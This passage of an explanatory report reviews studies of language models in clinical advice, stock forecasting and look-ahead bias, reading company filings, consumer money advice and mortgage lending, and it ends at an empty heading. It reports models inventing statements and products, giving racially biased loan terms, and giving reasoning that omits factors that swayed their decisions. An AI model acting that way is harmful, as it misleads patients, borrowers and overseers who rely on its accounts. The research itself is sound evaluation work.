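The health workers changed their prescriptions for 54% of patients and said in 95% of cases that the model had helped them provide better care. But the physicians found errors in 64% of the original plans, and the revisions reduced that share by only about one percentage point, which could easily be chance. The share of plans that left out a needed medicine fell 2.5 points from 38%, while the number of tests that the physicians thought unlikely to be useful rose from 8.0 to 10.2 per 100 patients.

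The laboratory results were mixed too. After reading the model's advice, health workers dropped 30 malaria tests that would have been negative, a useful saving, and one that would have been positive. In that case, the advice was to confirm a positive test before treating the patient, but the health worker removed the test and kept the drug. The advice also led health workers to add 27 anaemia tests. Only one was positive (3.7%), compared with 11% in the researchers' broader screening, but 27 tests are too few to show that the model chose patients badly.

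University physicians who read the notes rated the tool much more favorably than the on-site physicians did. They reviewed 59 patients, chosen because the on-site physician had seen a serious risk of harm or a large difference between the two plans. By their ratings, the model's help cut the share of plans with an error by 16 percentage points, from 63%. The on-site physicians' ratings of the same patients showed a drop of less than 4 points, which was not statistically significant.

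Much of this disagreement was about high blood pressure. The university physicians saw more value in treating it, while the on-site physicians may have doubted that treatment would work or that it was what the patient needed that day. The researchers had told the model to give high blood pressure low priority, but in the sample response they published, the model put it first for a patient with a joint problem.

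Either group of physicians could be right. The university physicians had more training. The on-site physicians had met the patients, but they ordered an anaemia test for only four of the 49 found to be anaemic. The disagreement is a reason for caution about the Kenyan results, because the clearest improvements there were also identified by physicians reading notes.

The Nigerian study also measured how well health workers filtered the advice. The model made almost four recommendations per patient. According to an automated comparison by GPT-5, 35% of the recommendations would have moved the plan further from the physician's. Health workers followed 34% of these and 37% of those that would have moved it closer, so they rejected helpful advice almost as often as unhelpful advice.

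### Potential harm and observed harm

*Potential harm* is the damage that advice could do if someone acted on it, while *observed harm* is damage that a patient suffers. In the review of the first version of AI Consult, physicians identified 115 potentially harmful recommendations, but follow-up found no patient who had been harmed by them.

*First, do NOHARM* (Wu, Nateghi Haredasht and colleagues, 2025) introduced a benchmark for potential harm, which the researchers expanded in 2026. It contains 100 cases based on real questions that doctors sent to specialists at Stanford Health Care, plus ten variations of each. For every case, the researchers listed many possible actions, such as ordering a blood test or starting a drug. Three physicians rated each action from 1 (very harmful to do) to 9 (very harmful to leave out).

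| Rating | What counts as an error | Severity | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9, 8 or 7 | Leaving the action out | Severe, moderate or mild | 24, 8 or 1 |
| 4 to 6 | Neither | None | One-third |
| 3, 2 or 1 | Recommending the action | Mild, moderate or severe | 1, 8 or 24 |

An error counted as severe only if all three physicians gave it the most extreme rating. In one case, a woman with advanced skin cancer wanted to keep taking an immunotherapy drug after a dangerous reaction to it. GPT-5.5 advised cancelling the next dose and urgently referring her to an allergy specialist. Gemini 2.5 Pro advised giving the dose with precautions, contrary to the specialists' recommendations.

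The overall score is F1 = 2*PR*/(*P* + *R*), where *P* is the weighted share of the model's recommendations that the physicians approved and *R* is the weighted share of the appropriate actions that the model included. A model with a *P* of 0.9 but an *R* of 0.5 scores 0.64, so incomplete advice lowers the score a lot.

Wu and colleagues tested 20 recent language models and four clinical tools that search medical sources before answering. Their advice contained a potentially severe error in 2.9% to 24.6% of cases, depending on the system. The clinical tools had the lowest rates of these errors. Doing nothing would have risked severe harm in 37% of cases, so even the worst system was safer than inaction. Every model did worse on altered versions of the cases, even though the changes didn't affect the right advice.

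Omissions made up more than 80% of the severe errors. Some may matter less in practice, because the automated grader often counted an action as missing if the model implied it without stating it. Many omissions involved counselling and follow-up, which a doctor might arrange without being told. The cases were also difficult enough that a doctor had consulted a specialist. Wu and colleagues warn against reading the percentages as rates of harm in real care.

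They also tested whether a model helps doctors with these cases. They gave 101 generalist physicians six cases each: two with ordinary resources but no AI, two with access to GPT-5.4, and two with any resource they liked. The physicians wrote better plans when they were allowed to use AI. This result is more encouraging than that of *Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning* (2024), a trial of 50 physicians in which access to a language model did not significantly improve diagnostic reasoning, though the tasks were different.

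The physicians with AI still scored lower than leading models did alone. Those who consulted a model sent it an average of 1.8 messages per case and often left its appropriate recommendations out of their plans. The researchers calculated that combining the physicians' own plans with everything GPT-5.4 had suggested would have produced a better score than either achieved separately. The scoring may favour the models because physicians may not write down steps they would take routinely, although both were instructed to give complete plans.

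### When the advice is deliberately wrong

*Automation bias* is the tendency to accept a machine's advice without adequate checking. It is hard to measure in ordinary use because errors may be rare and nobody knows what the clinician would have decided alone. Researchers therefore test for it by deliberately giving clinicians wrong advice.

*Augmentation or erosion?* (2026), a review of AI's effects on clinical reasoning, describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists rated 50 mammograms for signs of cancer. With each mammogram, they saw a suggested rating that they believed came from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were correct, to build trust, but 12 of the next 40 were wrong.

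| Radiologists' experience | Accuracy when the suggestion was right | Accuracy when it was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

Experience helped, but even the most experienced group got fewer than half of the mammograms right when the suggestion was wrong. The table probably overstates the harm from wrong advice, because correct suggestions may have raised the scores in the middle column. An experiment with 223 health professionals, summarised in *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness* (2026), did compare advised with unaided performance. Correct advice made accurate decisions much more likely, while wrong advice reduced accuracy significantly below the unaided level.

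Clinicians also accept wrong advice about real patients. *Black Box Warning*, a 2023 article on language models in infectious disease care, describes a study of heart tracings that a computer had wrongly read as atrial fibrillation, an irregular heartbeat. Clinicians accepted the wrong reading in a quarter of cases, and 10% of the cases led to unnecessary treatment with heart-rhythm drugs and blood thinners.

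The mammogram and heart-tracing studies did not involve language models. *Augmentation or erosion?* calls it plausible that fluent, confident language makes automation bias worse, but reports finding no study that had tested this directly. In the experiments by Steyvers and colleagues, longer explanations raised people's confidence without helping them spot errors, which is consistent with this idea, but the participants were not clinicians.

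Differences in effort may explain why the Kenyan clinical officers often failed to follow good advice despite automation bias. A radiologist can accept a suggested rating without doing anything more, while a clinical officer who accepts an alert may have to examine the patient again or explain a change of plan. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness* also reports that people defer to a machine more when its answer is harder to check. If effort is the cause, the same clinician could ignore a correct alert that creates work and accept a wrong answer that saves work.

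### Errors in written notes

A mistake in a medical record can affect later visits because other clinicians rely on the record. Physicians reviewing 1,469 responses from the first version of AI Consult found invented or clinically inaccurate statements in 50 of them (3.4%). In one, GPT-4o read the abbreviation "FGC" as female genital circumcision, when the clinical officer had meant "fair general condition". In another, it stated there were no signs of dehydration, although there was nothing in the notes about whether anyone had checked.

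These errors appeared in the model's feedback, not in the record, but the version of AI Consult used in the trial lets clinicians copy parts of its suggestions into their notes. Some mistakes are much easier to catch than others. Most clinical officers would notice a reference to circumcision in the notes of a patient with a cough, but "no signs of dehydration" looks like a routine finding, and only someone who remembers the examination could tell that nobody had checked.

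## Do language models forecast markets or remember them?

The outcome of almost every past investment is public. Pretraining text includes share prices, economic statistics and articles explaining why a stock rose or fell, so a language model may have been trained on the result of a trade before anyone asks it to make that trade. Researchers cannot avoid this contamination by writing new test material, as examiners can with medical questions, because market history is fixed.

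### A correct call on Kodak

Investors usually test a trading strategy with a *backtest*, which calculates how much money the strategy would have made on past data. The test is fair only if no trade uses information that became known after its date. A researcher can ensure this for an ordinary program by withholding later data, but a language model's weights may already contain that information. For example, a model backtested in 2026 on trades from March 2020 has already learned how the market moved that month (ThinkAdvisor, 2026). Testing a forecaster on events whose outcomes it has already seen inflates its results, and this inflation is called *look-ahead bias*.

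On 28 July 2020, Kodak announced a $765 million US government loan to make ingredients for COVID-19 drugs. In *Detecting Lookahead Bias in LLM Forecasts*, Gao, Jiang and Yan (2025) gave Meta's Llama 3.3 70B that day's headline, "Kodak Triples on Loan to Make Covid-19 Drug Ingredients", and asked whether the news was good, bad or neutral for the share price in the short term. The model answered "good" with full confidence, saying that the loan improved the company's prospects. The shares traded up roughly 318% the next day.

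This looks like sound analysis, but the decision was hard because the price had already tripled and a cautious trader might have expected it to fall back. The researchers then asked the model, without showing it the headline, whether Kodak's closing price went up or down on 29 July 2020. The model could answer "unknown", but it gave "up" a probability of about 0.9999. Its training data runs to December 2023 and almost certainly includes coverage of the jump. We therefore can't tell from the correct answer alone whether the model judged the loan on its merits or remembered what happened next.

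### What GPT-4o remembers

In *The Memorization Problem*, Lopez-Lira, Tang and Zhu (2025) tested how much a version of GPT-4o had memorized. They asked it for past prices and statistics, giving it only the name of the series and the date. They also showed it front-page headlines from the Wall Street Journal and asked when each had appeared. The model's training data ended in October 2023.

| | Before the cutoff | After the cutoff |
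|---|---|---|
| Average error in the S&P 500's daily closing level | 0.61% | 16.87% |
| Correct direction of the S&P 500's daily move | 80.6% | 45.7% |
| Average error in the US unemployment rate (percentage points) | 0.03 | 0.26 |
| Correct month and year for a day's headlines | 90.4% | 20.7% |

The model recalled month-end share prices from 2014 to September 2023 most accurately for large companies. Its average error was 3.2% for the largest of five size groups and 15.2% for the smallest. Backtests that use well-known stocks are therefore the most likely to reflect recall rather than forecasting.

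A model can make small errors without remembering the answer. When the researchers gave the model the index's level on the two previous days, its average error after the cutoff was only 0.64%, because the index seldom moves far in a day. But the model predicted the direction correctly only 54% of the time, little better than chance.

One common remedy is to tell the model to ignore information from after a given date. Lopez-Lira and colleagues told GPT-4o to use no information from after 2010 and asked whether US economic growth in each quarter exceeded 2.5%. When this rule appeared only in the standing instructions, the model was right for 97.6% of quarters up to 2010 and 98.0% of later ones. When the user's message repeated it, the model declined to answer for 38 of the 51 later quarters and was right for 69% of the other 13. The wording and position of the instruction therefore matter,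 but a refusal to answer doesn't show that the model can forecast without hindsight. In a separate test on daily S&P 500 levels, an instruction in the user's message raised the average error only from 0.61% to 0.81%.

Lopez-Lira and colleagues also explain why a better instruction would not solve the problem. Let θ be the model's weights, and let θₜ be the weights it would have had if training had stopped on date *t*. A fair backtest needs the answer that θₜ would give, but researchers can only observe the answer from θ. A correct answer may come from reasoning or recall, while a wrong one may be a genuine forecasting error or an imitation of someone who did not yet know the outcome. Without further assumptions, any observed answer is compatible with any answer from θₜ. The proof does not show that all backtests are wrong, and other evidence can still make recall more or less likely.

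A second remedy is to hide the company's identity. The researchers removed names, numbers, places and dates from the opening statements of earnings calls, in which executives discuss results with investors. GPT-4o still identified the company in every call from Apple, Meta and Microsoft, in 66% of calls from large companies overall and in 31% of calls from small ones. In one case, it correctly identified the furniture maker Ethan Allen and the first quarter of 2018 from text about production delays, order backlogs and a change in tax law.

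Masking did hide the date in most cases, which makes it harder for a model to recall what the shares did next. GPT-4o got both the quarter and the year right for 93% of Apple's calls but only 1% of Microsoft's. Masking also worked better on short texts. From a single masked headline, the model identified companies in the largest size group 7.5% of the time, compared with 1.4% for random guessing.

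### Measuring recall for one company on one day

Gao and colleagues measure recall instead of trying to prevent it. Their test has four steps:

1. Give the model a company's name, its stock ticker and a date, and ask whether the share price went up or down that day. The model must answer "up", "down" or "unknown".
2. Read the probabilities the model assigns to those words, and add the first two: LAP = *P*(up) + *P*(down). LAP stands for Lookahead Propensity. A value near 1 means that the model commits to an outcome, and a value near 0 means that it reports no memory of the day.
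3. In a separate prompt, show the model the previous day's headline and ask whether the news is good (+1), neutral (0) or bad (−1) for the share price. Call this signal *S*.
4. Estimate how the next day's return depends on both: return = φ*S* + η·LAP + δ(*S* × LAP) + company and date effects + error.

The product *S* × LAP is an interaction term, which lets the effect of the headline signal vary with LAP. Raising the signal by one step changes the predicted return by φ + δ·LAP. If δ is positive, the model's reading of the news predicts returns better on days whose outcome it seems to remember, which is a warning sign that the forecast relies partly on memory.

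The researchers applied the test to 91,357 Bloomberg headlines from 2012 to 2023. They estimated φ at 0.141 and δ at 0.162, with a *t*-statistic of 3.64 for δ (values above about 2 are unlikely to be due to chance). A one-step increase in the signal therefore predicted a return 0.14 percentage points higher when the model remembered nothing and 0.30 points higher when it was certain of the outcome.

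LAP varied as a measure of memory should. It averaged about 0.88 in 2020, when the pandemic filled the financial news, and was below 0.0001 for all 7,806 queries in 2024, after the training cutoff.

The positive δ could also arise because the model remembers heavily reported days best, and headlines may matter more on those days even to a reader with no hindsight. Gao and colleagues found no significant interaction in 2024, but LAP hardly varied that year, so the regression had little chance of detecting one. Their stronger evidence comes from the recall question alone. Before the cutoff, the difference *P*(up) − *P*(down) predicted the day's return even though the model had been given no news, so the information must have come from training.

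The model was also extracting something useful from the news, beyond what it remembered. In 2024, when recall was impossible, a one-step increase in the headline signal predicted a next-day return 0.44 points higher, compared with 0.21 points on average before the cutoff.

### Trading on both sides of the cutoff

In *Look-Ahead-Bench*, Benhenda (2026) tested whether recall affects a complete trading system. Language models managed a portfolio of Apple, Microsoft, Alphabet, Nvidia and Tesla shares for six months in 2021, which their training data covered, and six months in 2024, which it mostly did not. Buying the five stocks and holding them would have earned about 25% in each period. The comparison included Pitinf-Large, a commercial "point-in-time" model whose training data is supposed to stop in January 2020. The table shows how many percentage points each strategy finished above or below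 buying and holding.

| Strategy | April–September 2021 | July–December 2024 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek 3.2 | +20.7 | −1.0 | −21.8 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | +13.8 | −3.4 | −17.2 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | +19.3 | +4.0 | −15.3 |
| Pitinf-Large | +6.0 | +7.3 | +1.3 |
| Buy recent winners | +8.0 | +5.8 | −2.2 |
| Buy recent losers | −4.6 | −15.4 | −10.8 |
| Random trading | −13.9 | −24.2 | −10.3 |

The three ordinary models lost most or all of their advantage, as one would expect from look-ahead bias. But random trading, which doesn't rely on memory, also did 10 points worse in the second period, so some of the models' decline could come from a harder market. With only five stocks and two periods, the benchmark cannot separate the two causes precisely. The point-in-time model's steady results support the memory explanation, but the model is proprietary, so outsiders cannot verify its training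 cutoff.

Another approach is to subtract the memory while the model is answering. FinCAD, which Li, Wang and Ma (2026) introduced in *Summoning the Oracle to Slay It*, runs two prompts side by side. One contains the financial data for a stock on a given date. The other leaves out the data and encourages the model to recall what happened. At each step, every possible next token has a score *C* from the first prompt and *M* from the second, and FinCAD uses

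(1 + *a*)*C* − *aM*,

where *a* is larger when the model seems unusually confident about that stock on that date. Suppose that *a* is 1, that "buy" scores 2 with the data and 3 from memory, and that "sell" scores 1 and 0. The adjusted scores are 1 for "buy" and 2 for "sell", so the decision changes.

Li and colleagues tested five small open models on Nvidia, Microsoft, Apple, Netflix and Amazon. In a backtest from 2010 to 2020, Alibaba's Qwen2.5-14B turned $100,000 into $1,089,000 by trading Nvidia, but into $237,000 with FinCAD. Across the five stocks, FinCAD reduced Qwen's final balance by an average of 45%. In 2025, after the cutoff, the average change was under 2%. FinCAD reduced the final balance of Microsoft's Phi-4 by an average of 19% in the earlier period and did not change its 2025 results.

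This pattern would be expected if FinCAD removes memory and little else, but a fall in profit does not prove that the lost money came from memory. Even without FinCAD, Qwen2.5-14B made less on each of the five stocks than an investor who held them, which is a poor result for a model thought to remember their later prices. Llama 3.1 8B made 27% more money on average with FinCAD. Li and colleagues accept that they cannot tell how much of a portfolio's return came from memory and how much from reasoning.

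The researchers also checked whether a backtest's ranking of models matches their later performance. Across eleven models trading an S&P 500 fund, the average rank correlation between backtest and 2025 performance was 0.78. It rose to 0.85 with FinCAD but fell to 0.55 when they hid company names and to 0.48 when they gave stricter instructions to ignore the future. Each condition used a single run, so the gain from FinCAD may be due to chance, but the two simpler remedies clearly did not help here.

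### A remedy that failed its audit

Tests of these remedies can contain mistakes too. In March 2026, the first version of *MemGuard-Alpha* described a filter meant to discard forecasts contaminated by memory. It reported a 49% improvement and an exceptionally high Sharpe ratio of 4.11. (The Sharpe ratio is the return above that of a safe investment, divided by how much returns vary.) After peer review prompted an audit, Roy, Misra and colleagues (2026) reversed the paper's main conclusion in a second version.

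The audit found three errors. The researchers had charged trading costs to the competing strategies but not to their own. They had also treated test dates about three weeks apart as consecutive days, which inflated every Sharpe ratio roughly 4.5 times. Finally, the filter had no effect on 57% of stock-date pairs because it let every model through. With the errors corrected, no version of the filter beat the unfiltered forecasts after allowing for risk, and dropping the weakest model worked better than any of the filters.

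The filter's measure of memory was also faulty. It relied on *membership inference*, which uses a model's output probabilities to estimate whether a text was in its training data. The raw scores mostly reflected differences between models, though they seemed to work well. Once the researchers put all the models on the same scale, the scores were about as good as guessing at identifying which models had seen a date. The recall question used by Gao and colleagues works differently, so this result does not undermine it.

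Roy and colleagues deserve credit for publishing the reversal. They also cite a study by He and colleagues which suggests that the underlying problem may sometimes be small. It compared models trained only on text from before each test date with a much larger ordinary model, and found similar Sharpe ratios when both used news to predict the next day's returns.

### Trading when nobody knows the outcome

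Testing a model on events after its training cutoff rules out recall, and live trading is the safest test because the model must decide before anyone knows the result. Models have done well in some of these tests. In *StockBench* (2025), which covered four months the models had not seen in training, most models beat the 0.4% return from buying and holding, and several earned more than 2%. *When Agents Trade* (2025) reported that models often beat buying and holding in live markets. One system made almost 40% on the cryptocurrency Ether in one configuration but lost money on Bitcoin. A study that tries many combinations of model, system and asset will usually find some that do well by luck.

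Other results were much worse. In the first season of Alpha Arena, a contest run by the company Nof1, six models each received $10,000 to trade cryptocurrencies for just over two weeks in late 2025. ForkLog's *Four Out of Six AI Models Suffer Losses in Trading Tournament* reports that Qwen3 Max finished with $12,231 and DeepSeek with $10,489, while Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Pro, Grok and GPT-5 lost between 42% and 59%. (Protos' *LLM crypto trading contest finds LLMs can’t trade crypto* puts ChatGPT's loss at 63%.) A single run this short can't show whether any of the models could trade well.

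A trading account's profit may also have little to do with the language model. *Inside the Trading Loop* (Jia, Yu and colleagues, 2026) reported that a simulated account gained 34.5% between March and August 2026, while an S&P 500 fund gained 14.4%. But the account ran on fixed fallback rules, so the gain is weak evidence that a language model can pick stocks. The account also fell further from its peak than the fund did.

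Beating the market for a few months does not require skill, because a portfolio can simply take more risk. Analysts separate the two with the equation

portfolio return = α + β × market return + error.

*Beta* (β) measures how strongly the portfolio moves with the market, and *alpha* (α) is the average return that the market does not explain. A portfolio with a beta of 1.5 and no alpha gains 15% when the market rises by 10% and loses 15% when it falls by 10%.

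*LLM Trading Agents Earn Beta, Not Alpha* (2026), a benchmark designed to prevent look-ahead bias, compared models with simple alternatives. Some models beat an S&P 500 fund, but none had a statistically significant alpha, and a rule that follows price trends earned more than any of them. The models also earned as much without their news headlines. This suggests that these systems don't make money by understanding the news, although the headlines came from a single feed.

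A model can have a positive alpha even when a test finds no significant one. Suppose that a model's true alpha is 5% a year and that the unexplained part of its return has a standard deviation of 15% a year. After *T* years, the expected *t*-statistic is 5√*T*/15, which takes 36 years to reach 2, roughly the usual threshold for significance. Live tests lasting weeks or months can detect only very large skill, and luck can easily look like skill over such short periods.

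Skill at other tasks has not reliably predicted trading performance either. *LiveTradeBench* (2025) found that high scores on general benchmarks did not necessarily lead to better trading over 50 days. *Evaluating Investment Logic in Large Language Models* (2026) similarly found that models that could explain financial concepts often failed to trade on them profitably in a live contest in US shares.

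### Good forecasts and poor profits

Despite these trading results, forecasting contests show that language models can predict new events. In September 2026, AI systems took the top two places in the Metaculus Cup, a contest open to people and machines, as AFP reported in *Start-ups are betting on AI to predict the future* (October 2026). No AI had won it before. In *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (December 2026), Ben Wilson compared a team of ten professional forecasters with a team of the ten best bots on questions from May to August 2026. The professionals led by 0.26 points per question, a statistical tie, compared with a lead of 20 points in spring 2025.

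Contestants submit these forecasts before the events happen, so recall cannot explain the bots' success. The results also make some earlier criticism outdated. In *Why know-it-all LLMs make second-rate forecasters*, published after GPT-5's release in August 2025, Alexander Denev argued that language models adapt too slowly to changing conditions. Denev's company sells economic forecasts from simpler models. His tests covered numerical series such as inflation, so he may still be right about those.

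An accurate forecaster can still make no money, because trading profitably requires knowing something the price does not already reflect. If a contract pays $1 when an event happens, and the event's true probability is 70%, the contract is worth 70 cents on average. Even a perfect forecaster who buys it for 70 cents has an expected profit of zero. If it costs 68 cents and trading costs 3 cents, the forecaster loses a cent on average. A forecasting contest would still reward the 70% estimate, because it compares forecasts with outcomes or with other people's forecasts and has no trading costs.

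Trading costs also matter for the headline signals. Li and colleagues assume that buying or selling costs 0.1% of the amount traded, or 0.2% for a purchase and a later sale. The signal that Gao and colleagues measured was worth 0.14 points before the cutoff on days the model did not remember, which is less than that 0.2% cost. In 2024 it was worth 0.44 points, enough to cover the cost. However, investors might struggle to trade at the prices used in the calculation, and the signal's advantage should shrink as more of them use it.

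Frequent trading also turns small errors into larger losses. *PredictionMarketBench* (2026) replayed four markets from January 2026 in which people bet on events such as football games and the temperature in New York. OpenAI's small GPT-4.1 nano traded 2,077 contracts and lost 2.8%. A program that made random trades bought or sold only 83 contracts and lost 0.1%, while a simple rule of betting that prices would return to their recent average gained 1.7%. GPT-4.1 nano would have lost less if it had traded less, but four markets and one weak model cannot show how the best models would do.

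### Would similar models trade alike?

If many funds rely on the same few models, they might buy and sell the same assets at the same time. A fall in price could then lead many systems to sell together, which would push the price down further. Michael Sury, a finance professor at the University of Texas at Austin, raises this concern in *Keeping Humans in the Loop*. Sury cites research that Lopez-Lira presented to European regulators in June 2025, which found that trading agents with similar designs respond to similar market signals in correlated ways.

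Crowded trades are a danger with or without language models. Sury points to the summer of 2025, when funds that bet on some shares and against others lost an estimated 4% in under two months while the broad market rose 8%. The episode shows what can happen when computer-driven strategies hold similar positions, but it is not evidence that language models caused the crowding.

The trading tests suggest that different models do not always act alike. When models in Alpha Arena were given the same instructions, Grok, ChatGPT and Gemini bet on falling prices more often than the others, while Claude rarely did. In *LLM Trading Agents Earn Beta, Not Alpha*, even two runs of the same model diverged, and the gap between their final balances was more than half the gap between the best and worst models. But different final balances do not rule out similar trades, since two agents can both sell on the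 same bad day and trade differently the rest of the time.

Shared information may matter as much as shared models, because funds that use different models could still converge if they all give them the same news. Roy and colleagues describe research by Cao and others in which ChatGPT, trained in the United States, was more optimistic about Chinese companies than DeepSeek, trained in China. The difference disappeared when the researchers put Chinese news in the prompt.

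Differences in users' settings can reduce crowding. *What LLM Trading Agents Actually Do in Production* (2026) examined 3,505 agents that traded real money in a small cryptocurrency market for 21 days in early 2026. All of them used the same Qwen model, but their owners gave them different strategies and risk settings. The study focuses on those settings and the design of the trading software. The effect on crowding depends on whether owners choose varied settings or mostly copy what worked last month.

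Large funds may also be less exposed than fully automated agents. According to Sury, Man Group uses language models to draft the reasoning behind trades, and Bridgewater requires a portfolio manager to approve any trade its system suggests. Requiring approval slows a rush to sell, but managers who read similar summaries of the same news could still reach the same decision. To measure the risk, regulators would need to know which models each fund uses and what it holds, so they could check whether funds using the same model trade more alike than funds using different ones.

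## How reliable are they with financial documents, advice and lending?

Much of the financial work that people give to language systems has answers they can check straight away, such as a company's revenue last year or the current limit on tax-free savings. Price forecasts are different because nobody can tell whether they are right on the day a model makes them. Loan decisions are also harder to check, but a tester can change an irrelevant detail of an application and see whether the decision changes.

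### Finding the right number in a company filing

Companies listed on US stock exchanges file annual and quarterly reports with the Securities and Exchange Commission. To answer a question from a filing, a system has to find the right page, the right row of a table and the column for the right period, then apply the correct unit, such as thousands or millions of dollars. Some questions also need a calculation. A mistake at any of these steps can produce a believable number.

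In *Show Your Work*, Nandula (2026) tested the reading steps separately from the search. Ten models small enough to run on one consumer graphics card received three pages with each question. They had to state the figure and its unit, give the page number and copy the passage containing the figure. Software checked whether the passage was on that page. Of the 875 questions that the pages could answer, the share answered correctly with a valid quotation ranged from 17.1% for OLMo-3-7B to 82.7% for Alibaba's Qwen3.5-9B. Across all ten models, accuracy was 79% for current figures in the main financial statements, but 46% for figures about parts of a business and 41% for numbers in ordinary sentences.

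The ten models also gave 944 wrong answers that passed every check. Of these, 57% had the right digits but the wrong scale or unit, 30% came from the right line but the wrong period or column, and 13% were for the wrong item. Checking the quotation cannot reveal an error of scale or period, because the quoted line is genuine and contains the digits.

In one case, Qwen3.5-9B had to find Bank of America's "net change in derivatives" for the nine months to 30 September 2025. It quoted the correct line, which contains four figures. The benchmark used each company's latest filing as of November 2026.

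| Three months to Sept 2026 | Three months to Sept 2025 | Nine months to Sept 2026 | Nine months to Sept 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| −1,496 | 636 | −2,874 | 3,145 |

The model reported a loss of $2,874 million, supported by an accurate quotation, when the correct answer was a gain of $3,145 million. Nandula says only that the figure came from another column, but if the table followed the usual layout, the model gave the 2026 figure for 2025.

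Giving the models a second try after a failed check raised accuracy by up to 3.9 percentage points and took Qwen3.5-9B to 84.5%, the best result in the study. But it never reduced the number of wrong answers that passed, and for four models it increased that number significantly, since a model can pass by finding a line that contains its wrong figure. Reasoning before answering helped more, and OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b gave 112 undetected wrong answers per 1,000 questions at low reasoning effort but 56 at high effort. Nandula suggests making models quote the column heading and the unit as well, which would have exposed the Bank of America error.

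Larger models also have trouble with time periods. *Fin-RATE* (Jiang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tested 17 models, including GPT-5 with web search, on 7,500 questions about filings from 43 companies. Accuracy was 18.6% lower on questions about one company over several years than on questions about a single document, and 14.35% lower on questions comparing companies. Models tended to mix up periods and misdescribe trends in the multi-year questions, and in the comparisons they confused companies or invented differences between them. People checked every question, but the exact scores deserve some caution because DeepSeek-V3.2 helped write the questions and mark the answers, and was also one of the models tested.

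Better search removes some errors but not all. *FinSAgent* (2026) describes a system that splits a question into parts and looks for evidence on each. It made about 26 errors on a benchmark of analysts' questions, fewer than any system it was compared with. The paper calls numerical precision, such as rounding, the main remaining problem, but such mistakes accounted for only 15% of the errors, or about four answers. Misunderstanding the question accounted for the same share.

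### Money advice from chatbots

Good financial advice depends on current rules and on the customer's country and circumstances. In July 2026, the British consumer organisation Which? tested all three by putting 15 common questions to the free versions of five AI tools. Its specialists marked each answer out of 20 for accuracy and for four other qualities. Google's Gemini scored 67% for accuracy, Microsoft's Copilot 66%, Google's AI Overviews 61%, and ChatGPT and Perplexity 58% each. These percentages are average marks, not the share of answers that were correct.

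The tools did best on general questions with settled answers, such as how much the state pension pays, and worse when the answer had changed recently. Copilot and AI Overviews gave capital gains tax rates that had not applied since October 2024, and ChatGPT told people looking for a lost pension to use a service that had closed. When asked for the best savings rates, ChatGPT named a product that did not exist.

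The AI tools were better than might be expected at asking for missing information. When testers asked how much they could borrow for a mortgage, ChatGPT, Copilot and Perplexity asked for details including salary and deposit, while Gemini and AI Overviews at first asked only for salary. Josh Wilson, who ran the test, said in the podcast transcript *Can AI replace financial advice?* (Rowe) that the tools still struggled more with questions that depended on personal details.

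Leaving out the country caused a more serious problem. When the testers asked about travel insurance for existing medical conditions without saying they were in the UK, ChatGPT and Gemini gave the period that insurers look back over as 60 to 180 days. British insurers generally ask about conditions from at least the past two to five years. A traveller who followed the chatbots' answer could leave out a condition that the insurer expected them to declare.

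A customer can also supply a wrong fact. In *Can you trust AI?*, Laughlin describes an earlier test that involved asking ChatGPT and Copilot how to invest a "£25k annual Isa allowance". An ISA is a tax-free savings or investment account, and the allowance was £20,000. According to Which?, both chatbots missed the mistake. An adviser who knew the limit would have corrected it before discussing where to put the money.

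Google objected that 15 questions were not a representative sample, and OpenAI said that its own tests of ChatGPT with search switched on gave different results. Both points make the scores a weaker guide to how often the tools are wrong, but the examples still show that ordinary questions can produce harmful answers. Which? sells its own money guidance. It did not mark human advisers or a plain web search in the same way, so the test cannot show whether people would do better elsewhere.

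### The same loan application with a different applicant

Bowen, Stein and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring and Mitigating Racial Disparities in LLMs*, used 1,000 real US mortgage applications to test whether an applicant's race affects GPT-4 Turbo's lending decisions. They made six copies of each application, one for each combination of two races (Black or white) and three credit scores, and asked the model whether to approve the loan and at what interest rate. Because the copies were otherwise identical, any average difference between the races came from the race label.

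Further experiments either replaced the label with a name or city associated with one group, or kept the label and told the model to "use no bias". The table shows how much worse the model treated applications whose label, name or city indicated a Black applicant.

| Signal of race | Approval rate (percentage points lower) | Interest rate (percentage points higher) |
|---|---|---|
| Stated | 8.5 | 0.35 |
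| Stated, with "use no bias" | No detectable gap | 0.14 |
| Name | 1.3 | 0.10 |
| City | Not statistically significant | 0.06 |

Raising an applicant's credit score by 61 points raised the approval rate by 4.3 percentage points, so the 8.5-point gap was equivalent to about 120 points of credit score. The gaps were wider for riskier applicants. The higher interest rate recommended for Black applicants would cost a borrower with a score of 654 and an average-sized loan about $35,700 over 30 years. All eight models the researchers tried recommended higher rates for Black applicants. *Social Group Bias in AI Finance* (2025) also found the largest differences at low credit scores.

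GPT-4 Turbo also showed some skill at judging risk. Bowen and colleagues gave it approved loans with real credit scores and no mention of race, and the interest rates it suggested correlated strongly with those of real lenders. Its rates also helped predict which borrowers would fall behind on payments, even after controlling for the lenders' rates. With race hidden, the difference in rates between Black and white borrowers disappeared once the researchers accounted for credit risk.

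These models date from 2024 or earlier, and newer results are mixed. In *White Men Without Degrees Receive the Lowest Ratings from Large Language Models*, Chupilkin (2026) asked 18 models to rate applications for a $10,000 loan from 0 to 100, with income, debts, savings and credit score held constant. Black applicants were rated 0.94 points higher than white applicants on average, and 14 of the 18 models favoured them, though Claude Sonnet 5 rated them lower. In *Fair outputs, Biased Internals*, Tripathy and Buckmann (2026) changed only the applicant's name on mortgage applications and found almost identical approval rates for the two groups, 27.27% and 27.13%.

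The change in the direction of the bias could come from the task as well as the newer models, since Chupilkin tested a small consumer loan and measured a rating. A difference of one point in 100 also matters only to applicants close to a lender's cut-off. Still, the results show that a bank cannot assume which group a model will favour, or that it will favour any.

A model's explanation may not reveal what influenced its decision. In *Biases in the Blind Spot*, Arcuschin, Chanin and colleagues (2026) changed one detail at a time in 2,500 invented loan applications and looked for details that affected the decisions of seven models but that the models seldom mentioned in their reasoning. Five models approved women more often than men, by at most 2.8 percentage points. Claude Sonnet 4 approved applicants from minority religions 3.7 points more often. In one pair of applications, it treated the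 same level of debt as decisive against one applicant and acceptable for the other. Religion came up as a reason in only 12.4% of the cases where changing it changed the decision.

### When a fairer prompt backfires

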